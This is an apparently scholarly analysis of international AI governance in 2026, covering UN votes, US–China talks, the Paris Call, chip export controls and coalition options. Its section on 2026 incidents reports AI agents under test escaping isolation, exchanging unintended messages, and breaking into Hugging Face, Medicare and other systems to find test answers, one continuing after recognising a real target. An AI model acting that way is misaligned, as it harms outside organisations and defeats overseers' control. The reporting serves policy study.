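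The full Assembly is due to take up the draft in December 2026. It will probably pass, because resolutions of this kind need only a simple majority and abstentions do not count. The same split in votes would defeat a more ambitious text, such as one founding an AI inspectorate with a UN budget, which would need a two-thirds majority. With 136 states voting for or against, two-thirds is 91 votes, twelve more than Russia received.

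### What universal membership is worth

The best argument for the UN is that nearly every country belongs to it. In 2024 an advisory body that Guterres had appointed compared seven major AI initiatives outside the UN, including the principles adopted by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and the declarations from the first two AI safety summits. It found that the G7 countries had taken part in all seven and 118 countries in none. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. She wanted an AI developer to pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and her government to be able to switch off a model it had bought. Companies are unlikely to offer those terms unless many customers demand them together.

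The importance of the 118 countries depends on the regime's purpose. Almost none of them has a frontier developer, so their absence would barely weaken an agreement to restrain training. They matter more for controls on chips, which smugglers can send through any country with a port, and for incidents, which can begin or end anywhere. Their approval would add less to the regime's legitimacy by Buchanan and Keohane's standard, which counts only the consent of democracies, than on Voeten's account. On that account, broad approval matters because a government that breaks a rule nearly every country accepts can expect opposition from many others.

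However, the veto protects the states that most need restraining. The Stimson Center adds that the Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945, and that diplomats designed many of the UN's procedures in the age of the telegram. The Panel and the Dialogue seem to confirm this. Governments promised them in September 2024, created them eleven months later and held the first Dialogue almost a year after that.

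But the UN is slow mostly because governments disagree. The Security Council acted within weeks against terrorism in 2001 and over Syria in 2013, because the permanent members already agreed or had made a deal elsewhere. The same governments would still disagree in any other body that included them all, and a smaller group can move faster because it leaves some of them out.

The UN's lack of technical capacity is a good reason not to have it manage an AI safety regime. It has no laboratory that could test a frontier model and would struggle to match the salaries of people who can. Guterres himself said that institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, are "today not adequately equipped" for the shift of power from states to companies, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. But the UN does not need technical capacity to authorise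 a regime. The Security Council authorised the removal of Syria's chemical weapons without having chemists of its own.

The November vote showed another drawback of working through the UN, a universal body where each group of states adds its own priorities. The Russian draft combined support for a scientific panel with provisions on technology transfer, language and sovereignty, and governments that might have accepted some of these rejected the whole draft. Bapat and Morgan found something similar in economic sanctions, where coalitions with several demands were easier to divide. Developing countries could fairly answer that access matters to them, and that they have little reason to enforce safety rules on a technology they cannot get.

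### Endorsing a regime that others run

A middle view is that the UN should approve an AI regime and leave the work to others. The states that have the developers, chips and testing laboratories would agree on rules and set up a technical body. The General Assembly could then welcome the rules, and the Security Council could urge or order all states to apply them. The financial task force, the nuclear inspectors and the chemical weapons inspectors in Syria each followed part of this pattern. The Center on International Cooperation sees AI diplomacy moving in a similar direction, with groups of like-minded states, a narrow agreement between the United States and China, and UN processes that might eventually bring these efforts together.

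This has practical advantages. Work can start before any proposal wins a UN vote, and the UN does not have to hire people it cannot afford. It also fits what several parties have asked for. The Finnish and Norwegian text refers to building on existing mechanisms, and Guterres wants compatible national systems. Even the United States might accept a technical arrangement among a few states that it would never accept if the UN created it, although a government that objects to a scientific panel may also object to endorsement.

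A veto could still block any endorsement by the Council, even one that only urged states to act. If the Assembly's vote resembled the one in November, with 79 states in favour and the main suppliers of chips opposed, its endorsement would give the regime no legal force and little political standing.

Timing would be the hardest part. If the founders wait until the rules are complete, the 118 countries will be approving a text they had no part in writing, as the Caribbean states on the financial task force's first blacklist complained. If the founders open the negotiations to everyone at the start, they may repeat the Second Committee's quarrel. They could compromise by letting the UN attach conditions to its approval, as the International Monetary Fund did when it made the task force drop its blacklist in return for help. For AI, the conditions might include seats on the technical body for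 states without developers, written reasons for any decision to withhold chips, and money for incident-response teams in poorer countries. The founders would have to want the UN's approval enough to accept such conditions, and in November 2026 the most important of them did not appear to want it.

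## Agreements on AI outside the United Nations

The governments with the most influence over frontier AI have mostly made their arrangements without the UN. In the second half of 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, France persuaded some states and companies to sign a list of promises, and China launched its own organisation. The United States has also coordinated export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools with the Netherlands and Japan since 2023. Of these four arrangements, only the export controls carry a serious penalty for companies that break the rules.

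### Washington and Beijing

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in late September 2026 to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. Their officials had already discussed AI alongside that month's trade talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

The US and China published separate accounts, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The accounts match closely except in their name for the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said the leaders had agreed to use that term. China called it AI, and its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

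China and the United States differed more seriously about the dialogue's purpose. A Chinese spokesman called it an "important pathway" for AI governance and said that the UN should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. That same week, the United States had told the Security Council that it opposed global governance of AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident involving its models, and hoped to compare ways of testing models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary listed no such topics. Neither government has said who will staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what should happen after an alert.

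Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said that if AI agents from one country got into sensitive infrastructure in the other, it was unclear how the first government would convince the second that it had not ordered an attack.

The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar problem in two steps. Their 1963 hotline agreement specified the cable route and the machines at each end, but left each side to judge what counted as an emergency. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. The AI channel so far has no publicly known equipment or duty to notify. A channel also works only if the other side is willing to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined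 a call from his American counterpart.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters in Washington that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but he gave no content, date or method, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted. His two statements are compatible, since a deal between two presidents is not a global rule.

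Bessent was slightly more definite, saying the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account of the meeting mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems, according to volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. The agreement Bessent described covers far more than the November 2024 statement by President Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. However, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

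Two presidents authorised this track and no legislature has ratified it, so either government can drop it at will. No other country takes part. The only penalty for concealing an incident would be the other government's anger. That may be enough for some purposes, because each side gains by warning the other of an accident that might otherwise be mistaken for an attack. An agreement to give such warnings is self-enforcing in Barrett's sense. Each side gains much less by admitting an embarrassing failure that the other has not noticed.

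At the start of December, Trump and Xi were still due to meet again in the middle of the month at the G20 summit near Miami (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). The G20's leaders were also due to adopt the Carolina Principles, which the United States wrote and every G20 government, including China's and Russia's, endorsed before the Washington summit. Eastland, in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, describes them as non-binding advice to regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new AI regulators. China had thus supported American advice against new AI regulators while asking for a larger role for the UN. It may have thought that non-binding advice would not constrain it.

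### The Paris Call

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. They agreed on a declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The official list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has nine states (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, leaving out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and adding the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

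Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign the Call, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Two permanent members of the Security Council, France and Britain, did sign, although neither had signed the appeal by Finland and Norway in September.

The signatories made several kinds of promise:

- They will build a common framework for testing frontier models, covering misuse in cyberattacks and weapons as well as loss of human control. They will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format.
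- Developers will disclose what their models can do and their known risks. They will also install mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use.
- They will share information on serious incidents and work towards classifying them in the same way.
- Governments will offer confidential channels through which employees can report serious risks without fear of retaliation.

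The wording varies in firmness. The promise about shutdown mechanisms has few qualifications and covers models that the public never sees, where some of the worst accidents could happen, but it leaves open when a developer should use the mechanism. Developers will support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On incidents, the signatories agree only to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help".

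The French AI safety group CeSIA says that the Call lacks a means of enforcement, and Stanciuc adds that it contains no shared risk limits. Both points are fair. The signatories created no secretariat and no procedure for judging whether a company has kept its commitments. Any penalty would have to come from national or EU law. For example, a developer that sells its models in the European Union can already be fined under the EU's AI Act, whether or not it signed the Call.

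The Call might have included promises like those made in Seoul in May 2024 by sixteen companies, including Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The companies promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company set its own thresholds, so these were not shared limits either, but each had at least promised to stop at some point. The Paris declaration refers to the Seoul commitments as groundwork but does not repeat the promise to stop.

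The argument for the Call is that it can start work governments need done before they can write binding rules. A law that requires "adequate" testing means little until there is agreement on how to test. The financial task force also began with non-binding standards, though its members controlled access to the largest banks. The Paris signatories include OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the US government, which regulates both.

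### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and China launched it a year later. The proposal aimed to promote joint innovation, help developing countries and coordinate governance. Governments would bring their rules and technical standards closer together while respecting one another's national policies. China suggested Shanghai as the headquarters.

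The timing of the proposal suggested a rival bid for leadership, because it came three days after the Trump administration published an AI action plan in which it told American officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. A year later, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described a growing gap between the two countries.

China's proposal included no inspectors or penalties. An organisation built mainly to share technology can punish a member only by withholding its help. The effect would depend on how much the member needed that help, as with the nuclear agency's power to suspend technical help. A poor country that relied on Chinese models and data centres might fear a suspension a great deal, while an American developer would hardly notice one.

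China's offer of help is still serious. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal and the Paris Call are mostly about restraint, whereas many developing countries worry more about being left without the technology. China's critics answer that it would set the terms of access and gain influence over standards in the countries it supplied. The offer could both help those countries and give China this influence. Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that supplied research reactors to friendly countries, helped the recipients and gave the United States similar influence.

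Chinese officials present the new organisation as a supplement to the UN's work, and it could be one if it carried out programmes that UN members had agreed on. It could also draw money and attention away from the UN's own Panel and Dialogue. How it relates to them will depend largely on whether states that distrust China join.

### Controls on chips and chipmaking tools

Very few companies can make the chips used to train frontier models, or the machines that produce them. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and Japanese companies supply much of the other equipment.

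In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips and the tools for making them. It acted alone at first, and American toolmakers complained that foreign competitors would take their customers. In January 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to adopt similar controls, but the three governments have never published the terms of their agreement.

No international body authorised the controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinates exports of weapons and sensitive technology, decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, could have blocked them. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan therefore bypassed it, and each licenses its own companies' exports under its own law. The Dutch and Japanese rules do not name China but are widely understood to target it. China began a case at the World Trade Organization in December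 2022, arguing that the American controls broke trade rules. The United States replied that matters of national security were not for the organisation to review.

The penalties are substantial. In 2025 Cadence, an American company, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for selling chip-design tools to a Chinese military university. American law also applies to foreign companies. Under the foreign direct product rule, they may need an American licence to export products they made with American technology.

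| Date | Government | Step |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Restricts advanced chips and chipmaking tools |
| July 2023 | Japan | Requires licences for 23 types of tool |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Requires licences for ASML's better deep ultraviolet machines |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Takes over licensing of two older machines that the US had restricted |
| December 2024 | United States | Widens its controls on foreign-made tools but exempts Japan and the Netherlands |
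| December 2025 | United States | Decides to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China |
| November 2026 | United States | Restricts Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres |

The Netherlands and Japan have matched most of the United States' export controls, usually some months later. They share some of its worries about Chinese military power. They also had reason to expect that, if they refused, the United States would extend its own rules to their companies. In December 2024, the United States rewarded countries that had equivalent controls with an exemption. It thus made the kind of threat to its partners that Barrett, using his model, recommends making to outsiders.

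But the controls cost the partners more than they cost most American companies. In 2024, China accounted for over a third of sales at ASML and about two-fifths at Tokyo Electron, the largest Japanese toolmaker. American officials spent much of that year pressing the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing machines already in Chinese factories. China can also retaliate. In 2023, it announced export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, within days of the Dutch government publishing its rules.

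More recently the United States has been the least consistent of the three. While its partners kept their restrictions on tools, Trump allowed sales of the H200, a powerful though not top-tier Nvidia chip. KJZZ reports that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent took a harder line. After the Republican Party lost the midterm elections and a scandal broke at Nvidia, the government tightened the rules again. On 16 November 2026 it restricted remote access, through which Chinese companies rent chips abroad instead of buying them. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which had expected China to get nearly a third of its advanced computing power this way by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips.

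If a leading state wins partners partly by accepting losses itself, as Martin found, the United States made a mistake by allowing Nvidia to sell H200s to China. A Dutch minister will find it harder to explain ASML's lost orders to parliament while Nvidia has permission to sell. According to Bessent, China ordered few H200s because it wanted to develop its own chips, so the United States weakened the example it set for partners and gained little revenue.

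China's response in November was cautious. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the new restrictions broke the two leaders' understandings. But on 24 November it extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes an economist who thought Xi saw his relationship with Trump as the best way to prevent further controls. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the chip restrictions to test that relationship.

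The chip controls have a basic defect as a way to enforce AI safety, because they are meant to slow China's military and technological progress and China cannot get them lifted by making its models safer. A penalty that stays in force whatever the target does can weaken the target, but gives it no reason to change its behaviour. Iran cooperated best with inspectors when their reports could lead to sanctions relief. The governments of chip-supplying countries could offer China a similar bargain, with more chips in return for inspections of its data centres, but they would first have to decide that making Chinese AI safer matters more to them than staying ahead of China.

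### The case for a coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that democracies keep their lead in AI by forming an "entente". This coalition would secure its supply of chips, develop powerful AI quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking tools. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the economic benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and might eventually accept the same offer.

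Amodei's reasoning rests partly on a fear that an authoritarian government with the best AI could dominate other countries and keep its own people under permanent control. On this view, an agreement that preserved a balance between the United States and China might still turn out badly even if it prevented accidents.

There are also practical arguments for a coalition of democracies. Democracies publish more about their companies, have freer courts and journalists, and often already share intelligence, so they can more easily check whether the others are keeping their promises. A few of them control the supply of chips and tools, so the coalition could penalise outsiders from the start. It would also easily meet Buchanan and Keohane's requirement of democratic consent.

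The main objection is that the coalition excludes China, the country whose restraint matters most. Rules that do not apply in China would not protect even the coalition's own citizens from a reckless Chinese developer. Exclusion may also make China less careful. A government that expects its rivals to use AI for military superiority has strong reasons to build its own as fast as it can and to treat proposals for inspection as espionage.

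The plan also limits what the coalition can do about its own developers. To keep its lead, it has to go on building more capable systems, and any pause to make them safer uses up some of that lead. Bessent, stating the American government's position, said that American laboratories needed to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Supporters answer that a large lead gives the coalition time to pause. This is true of a two-year lead but not of a lead of a few months, so much depends on how well the chip controls work. Trump has said that China will make its own chips if it cannot buy American ones, though Bessent thinks it is probably many years behind.

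Events in 2026 partly support each side. China agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel while the chip controls were in force, and kept talking after the United States tightened them, so the controls have not ruled out cooperation on safety. But the talks have required very little of China, and nobody has yet tested whether it would accept inspection by a group that was trying to hold it back. Amodei's proposal to the Security Council for narrow agreements open to every country suggests that he does not see the coalition as a substitute for talking to China.

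The coalition Amodei described also does not exist, mainly because of the United States, which declined to sign the Paris Call and prefers to deal with Xi directly. On 20 November Trump said that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, but half of Amodei's plan was to share the technology with friendly countries. Without the United States, a coalition of democracies would still control the Dutch and Japanese machines, but not Nvidia's chips or most of the leading developers.

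### Several overlapping bodies

If no single group includes everyone who matters, governments could rely on several. Political scientists call this a regime complex, a set of institutions that govern parts of the same issue with none in charge of the rest. Keohane and Victor (2011) argued in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* that such a set may work better than one comprehensive treaty when governments' interests differ widely and nobody is sure what will work. Countries can agree on one part of the problem while still arguing about the others, and can change one institution without renegotiating everything.

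AI fits that description well, and a rough division of labour is already visible. The United States and China would warn each other of incidents and perhaps exchange limited technical information. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks this is a plausible place to begin. The Paris group would agree on how to test models, the UN and China's new organisation would help poorer countries, and the chip suppliers would impose the penalties. A dispute in one body need not stop the others. For example, the chemical weapons inspectors continued to name attackers in Syria after Russia had blocked the Security Council's investigation.

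Keohane and Victor also warned that a regime complex can produce conflicting rules or gridlock. A state can take its case to whichever body suits it best. A government that disliked the Paris group's testing standards could point to the Carolina Principles and refuse to create a regulator, or adopt weaker standards from another organisation and say it was following international practice. Small countries, with few diplomats and fewer AI experts, would struggle to follow the work of all these bodies.

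For AI, the gaps are currently more serious than the conflicts. The Paris signatories have promised to improve safety but created no penalties. The chip controls carry penalties, but they set no safety standard for buyers to meet. The United States and China have a channel for incidents but have not publicly defined what counts as an incident. The Paris signatories plan to agree on a classification of incidents, but neither the United States nor China is among them.

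Because the Netherlands and Japan both signed the Paris Call and control exports of chipmaking tools, they are well placed to press for a system in which a country gets chips and tools more easily if independent testers have examined its largest models using the Paris group's methods. Governments would then know what they had to do to qualify, as they do when they try to get off the Financial Action Task Force's grey list. But the two countries could apply such a condition only to their own tools. The United States decides who gets Nvidia's chips, and in late 2026 it was treating them mainly as leverage in its trade talks with China.

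## The AI agent incidents of 2026 as a triggering event

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. The Paris Call and the American–Chinese incident channel both followed within four months. At least one government reversed its policy because of what agents had done that summer. But much of the diplomacy also had other causes, and by December none of it had produced a binding international rule.

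### What the agents did

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, with reduced safeguards and supposedly without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around their isolation, exchanged messages that OpenAI had not intended, and broke into Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly called it "an unprecedented cyber incident".

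The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that there was no sign they had tampered with its public models. The break-in did not improve the agents' test scores. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents leaving messages and using the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the messages.

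OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations, beginning in April. Anthropic and a testing partner had wrongly believed that the test machines were offline, and had told the models so. In the most serious case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour. One model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while the newest model stopped.

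The third case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into Medicare's statistics portal and read internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, shows that OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not report it until 10 September. It emailed an inbox for public tip-offs, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office did not hear of the breach for nine days.

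| Affected body | Breach | Developer identified it | Affected body learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Same week, by its own detection | 16 July |
| Three organisations (Anthropic's tests) | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September | 24 September |

These incidents only partly fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, in which the public and officials learn of the harm at practically the same time. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for about four weeks before telling Australia, and the Australian government then had two weeks to prepare its announcement. Outsiders also depended heavily on the developers' accounts, although the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack independently.

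### Who changed position

| Date | Government or company | Step | Compared with its earlier position |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | UN General Assembly | Creates the Panel and the Dialogue without a vote | Before the disclosures |
| December 2025 | Australia | Drops its plan for mandatory AI rules | Before the disclosures |
| February 2026 | United States | Votes against appointing the Panel's members | Before the disclosures |
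| June 2026 | United States | Orders Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models | Before the disclosures |
| 23 July 2026 | Anthropic | Stops its cyber evaluations | Changed |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Reports that it has delayed advanced training runs | Changed |
| 21 September 2026 | Leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission | Call for mandatory testing | New for Australia; the EU already had binding rules |
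| 22–23 September 2026 | United States | Rejects global governance of AI | Restated |
| 23 September 2026 | China | Calls for regulation and cooperation across borders | Restated |
| Late September 2026 | United States and China | Agree on a dialogue and an incident channel | Changed, after earlier talks |
| 26 September 2026 | Singapore | Proposes a UN convention on AI safeguards | New proposal |
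| 9 November 2026 | France, Britain and seven other states | Sign the Paris Call | France put more weight on safety; Britain restated |
| 10 November 2026 | Australia | Promises an AI regulator and mandatory reporting | Changed |
| 20 November 2026 | United States | Announces "joint guardrails" with China | Changed, in words |
| 24 November 2026 | UN Second Committee | Splits 79–57 over a text supporting the Panel and the Dialogue | Moved the other way |

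Australia's change is the easiest to trace. Its national AI plan of December 2025 abandoned proposed mandatory rules for high-risk systems and relied on existing laws, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. After the Medicare breach, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ordered an urgent review and accepted all its recommendations on 10 November. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that companies will have to disclose cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, and that a new regulator will evaluate models and be able to impose "significant penalties". The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Australia, like every other G20 government, had earlier endorsed American advice against creating new AI regulators.

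Australia's response was large for an incident that did little damage. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Albanese told reporters he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The delay probably strengthened the case for a law more than the breach did. OpenAI and Anthropic later acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could decide for themselves whether to notify anyone, and said they would welcome a legal duty to notify. Australia was also more ready to act than most countries because it had already quarrelled with American technology companies over copyright and children's use of social media.

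Other governments mostly moved in directions they already favoured. Britain's support for a call about safety in November 2026 was consistent with its position at a summit in Paris in February 2025, where it declined to sign a declaration partly because it thought the text said too little about security. France changed its emphasis more, having used the 2025 summit largely to promote investment. The United States restated its opposition to global rules. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that on 22 September, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face became public, Trump rejected any international scheme for governing AI.

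The Second Committee's split in November was a step back from the earlier consensus, but it was mostly over Russia's draft and had little to do with the incidents.

### Other explanations

The diplomatic calendar accounts for much of the timing. Leaders gather at the UN every September, and the Security Council had already discussed AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025, so it might well have discussed it again anyway. The Dialogue in Geneva was also scheduled long before the July break-in.

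But the calendar does not explain what the leaders discussed. The UN's scientific panel, which issued its brief on agents in September, called the Hugging Face break-in "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people might lose control of AI, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. The panel could respond within about two months because governments had created it a year earlier. The UN's existing bodies therefore helped the incident have an effect, so they are not really a rival explanation for that effect.

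The Medicare breach cannot explain the Finnish and Norwegian appeal of 21 September, because Australia announced the breach three days later. The breach may have influenced Albanese, who signed the appeal about two days after his office learned of it, though he may already have decided to sign.

Company heads also pressed governments to act, and the chiefs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council on 23 September. OpenAI's leaders had already proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency in May 2023, but governments had not created one. By 2026 company heads could cite their own companies' failures as evidence, so their appeals were partly a result of the incidents.

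The incidents' influence on the United States and China is harder to judge. Officials from the two countries had already held a formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and Trump and Xi had other reasons to meet. In The Straits Times, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that Trump's confidence in America's lead over China "gives him more leeway" to approve talks on AI, an explanation that does not depend on the incidents. Some influence is still likely, because the two leaders chose to set up a channel for incidents two months after agents had caused one.

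A series of technology outages may also have prompted Trump's November announcement of "joint guardrails". The outages had halted air travel across the United States, disrupted banking and national security systems, and affected hundreds of millions of Microsoft users worldwide. KJZZ noted that Trump was under pressure over them, and described the announcement as a new move for a president who had been adamant that regulation would hold back American companies. The White House cyber director lost his job the day before Trump spoke.

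No reliable source attributes the outages to AI agents. The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026) reports that the top American intelligence official called them separate failures associated with maintenance and technical changes, not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. Cybersecurity experts told Reuters that companies had probably caused them by hurrying to patch newly discovered flaws, which AI tools make easier to find. If so, AI contributed indirectly. The outages disrupted far more people's lives than the agent incidents did, and may have mattered more to Trump.

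### Agreement on concern and on substance

The incidents produced wide agreement that agents are a problem, but much less agreement on what governments should do. Twenty countries backed the September appeal and nine signed the Paris Call, neither of which is legally binding. At least five countries supported both. No permanent member of the UN Security Council signed the appeal, and only two signed the Paris Call.

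Singapore has proposed a binding convention, but governments have not begun to negotiate it. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said that countries do not trust one another, and wanted to start with comparable tests and incident reports. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration asking the General Assembly to open negotiations, but legislators cannot commit their governments. The Assembly is due to discuss AI informally on 15 December.

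The Security Council issued binding orders 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and 37 days after the sarin attack at Ghouta. By 1 December 2026, 138 days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, no international body had issued a comparable order on AI. The comparison is a little unfair, because those two attacks killed many people and no AI agent is known to have killed anyone.

Incident reporting is the closest thing to a point of agreement on substance. It features in the September appeal, the Paris Call, the American–Chinese channel, Singapore's proposal and Australia's planned law. It fits what went wrong over Medicare, and it is one of the least demanding measures to ask for, since a developer can report an incident without giving up a model or slowing its work. The Paris and American–Chinese commitments on incidents remain vague, though.

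### The Bletchley summit of 2023

Governments had already reached a broader agreement on AI risk without any accident. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months hundreds of millions of people had used it or heard about it. Scientists and company heads signed public warnings in the spring of 2023. That November, at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

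Bletchley drew more signatories, and more important ones, than the appeals of 2026. One reason is that its declaration asked governments only to recognise a danger and keep talking, whereas the September appeal asked for mandatory testing and a possible international institution. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that states readily join treaties that change little. Another reason is that the American government wanted to be part of such an agreement in 2023 but not in 2026. No incident in the summer of 2026 was serious enough to outweigh that change in position.

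Bletchley had lasting results. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test models, and further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. But by the Paris summit of February 2025 many governments were talking more about investment than about danger, and the United States refused to sign the declaration. The fading of attention that Anthony Downs described partly explains this shift, as do elections and competition for AI companies. Demonstrations of what AI can do also support both hopes and fears, so ChatGPT gave governments a reason to build AI as well as to restrain it.

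### The case for a warning shot

Many people who want strict rules on AI expect to get them only after a "warning shot", an incident serious enough to frighten governments but not so serious that they cannot recover. The argument is that until then, leaders must weigh the certain burdens of regulation against a danger they know only from forecasts. After an incident, they would see that the danger is real and that their own country is exposed. They would then accept inspections and limits that they would have refused a month earlier, and voters would accept the burdens. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a warning shot "for us and for the world".

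Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that an AI-enabled terrorist attack, a near miss or clear experimental evidence could lead even rivals to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly. They cite the aftermath of 11 September and of the Cuban missile crisis, but add that states might still cooperate only if they could verify one another's compliance.

The Cuban case supports them on both points. The United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating about nuclear tests since 1958. They came close to nuclear war in October 1962, and by August 1963 they had agreed on a hotline and a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could detect most of the banned tests from outside the other's territory. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on inspections. The crisis helped them finish part of an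 existing negotiation, but fear alone did not solve the problem of verification.

### Why a warning may not be enough

An ambiguous incident can leave everyone more confident in what they already believed, and governments can choose whichever interpretation of the 2026 incidents suits them. Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which suggests that laboratories mainly need more secure tests. OpenAI found that its models had behaved in misaligned ways, which supports changing how developers train them. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that the break-in proved "a point we've long believed", that safety depends on openness and broad access to AI. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, wants governments to license developers, exclude unsafe companies from their markets and halt work on the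 most dangerous capabilities.

The 2026 incidents were also unusually easy to discuss because no government could plausibly blame a rival. American models had broken into the systems of an American company and of a US ally. If Chinese AI agents had shut down an American hospital, the United States might have treated it as an attack, and China would have had reason to conceal what it knew.

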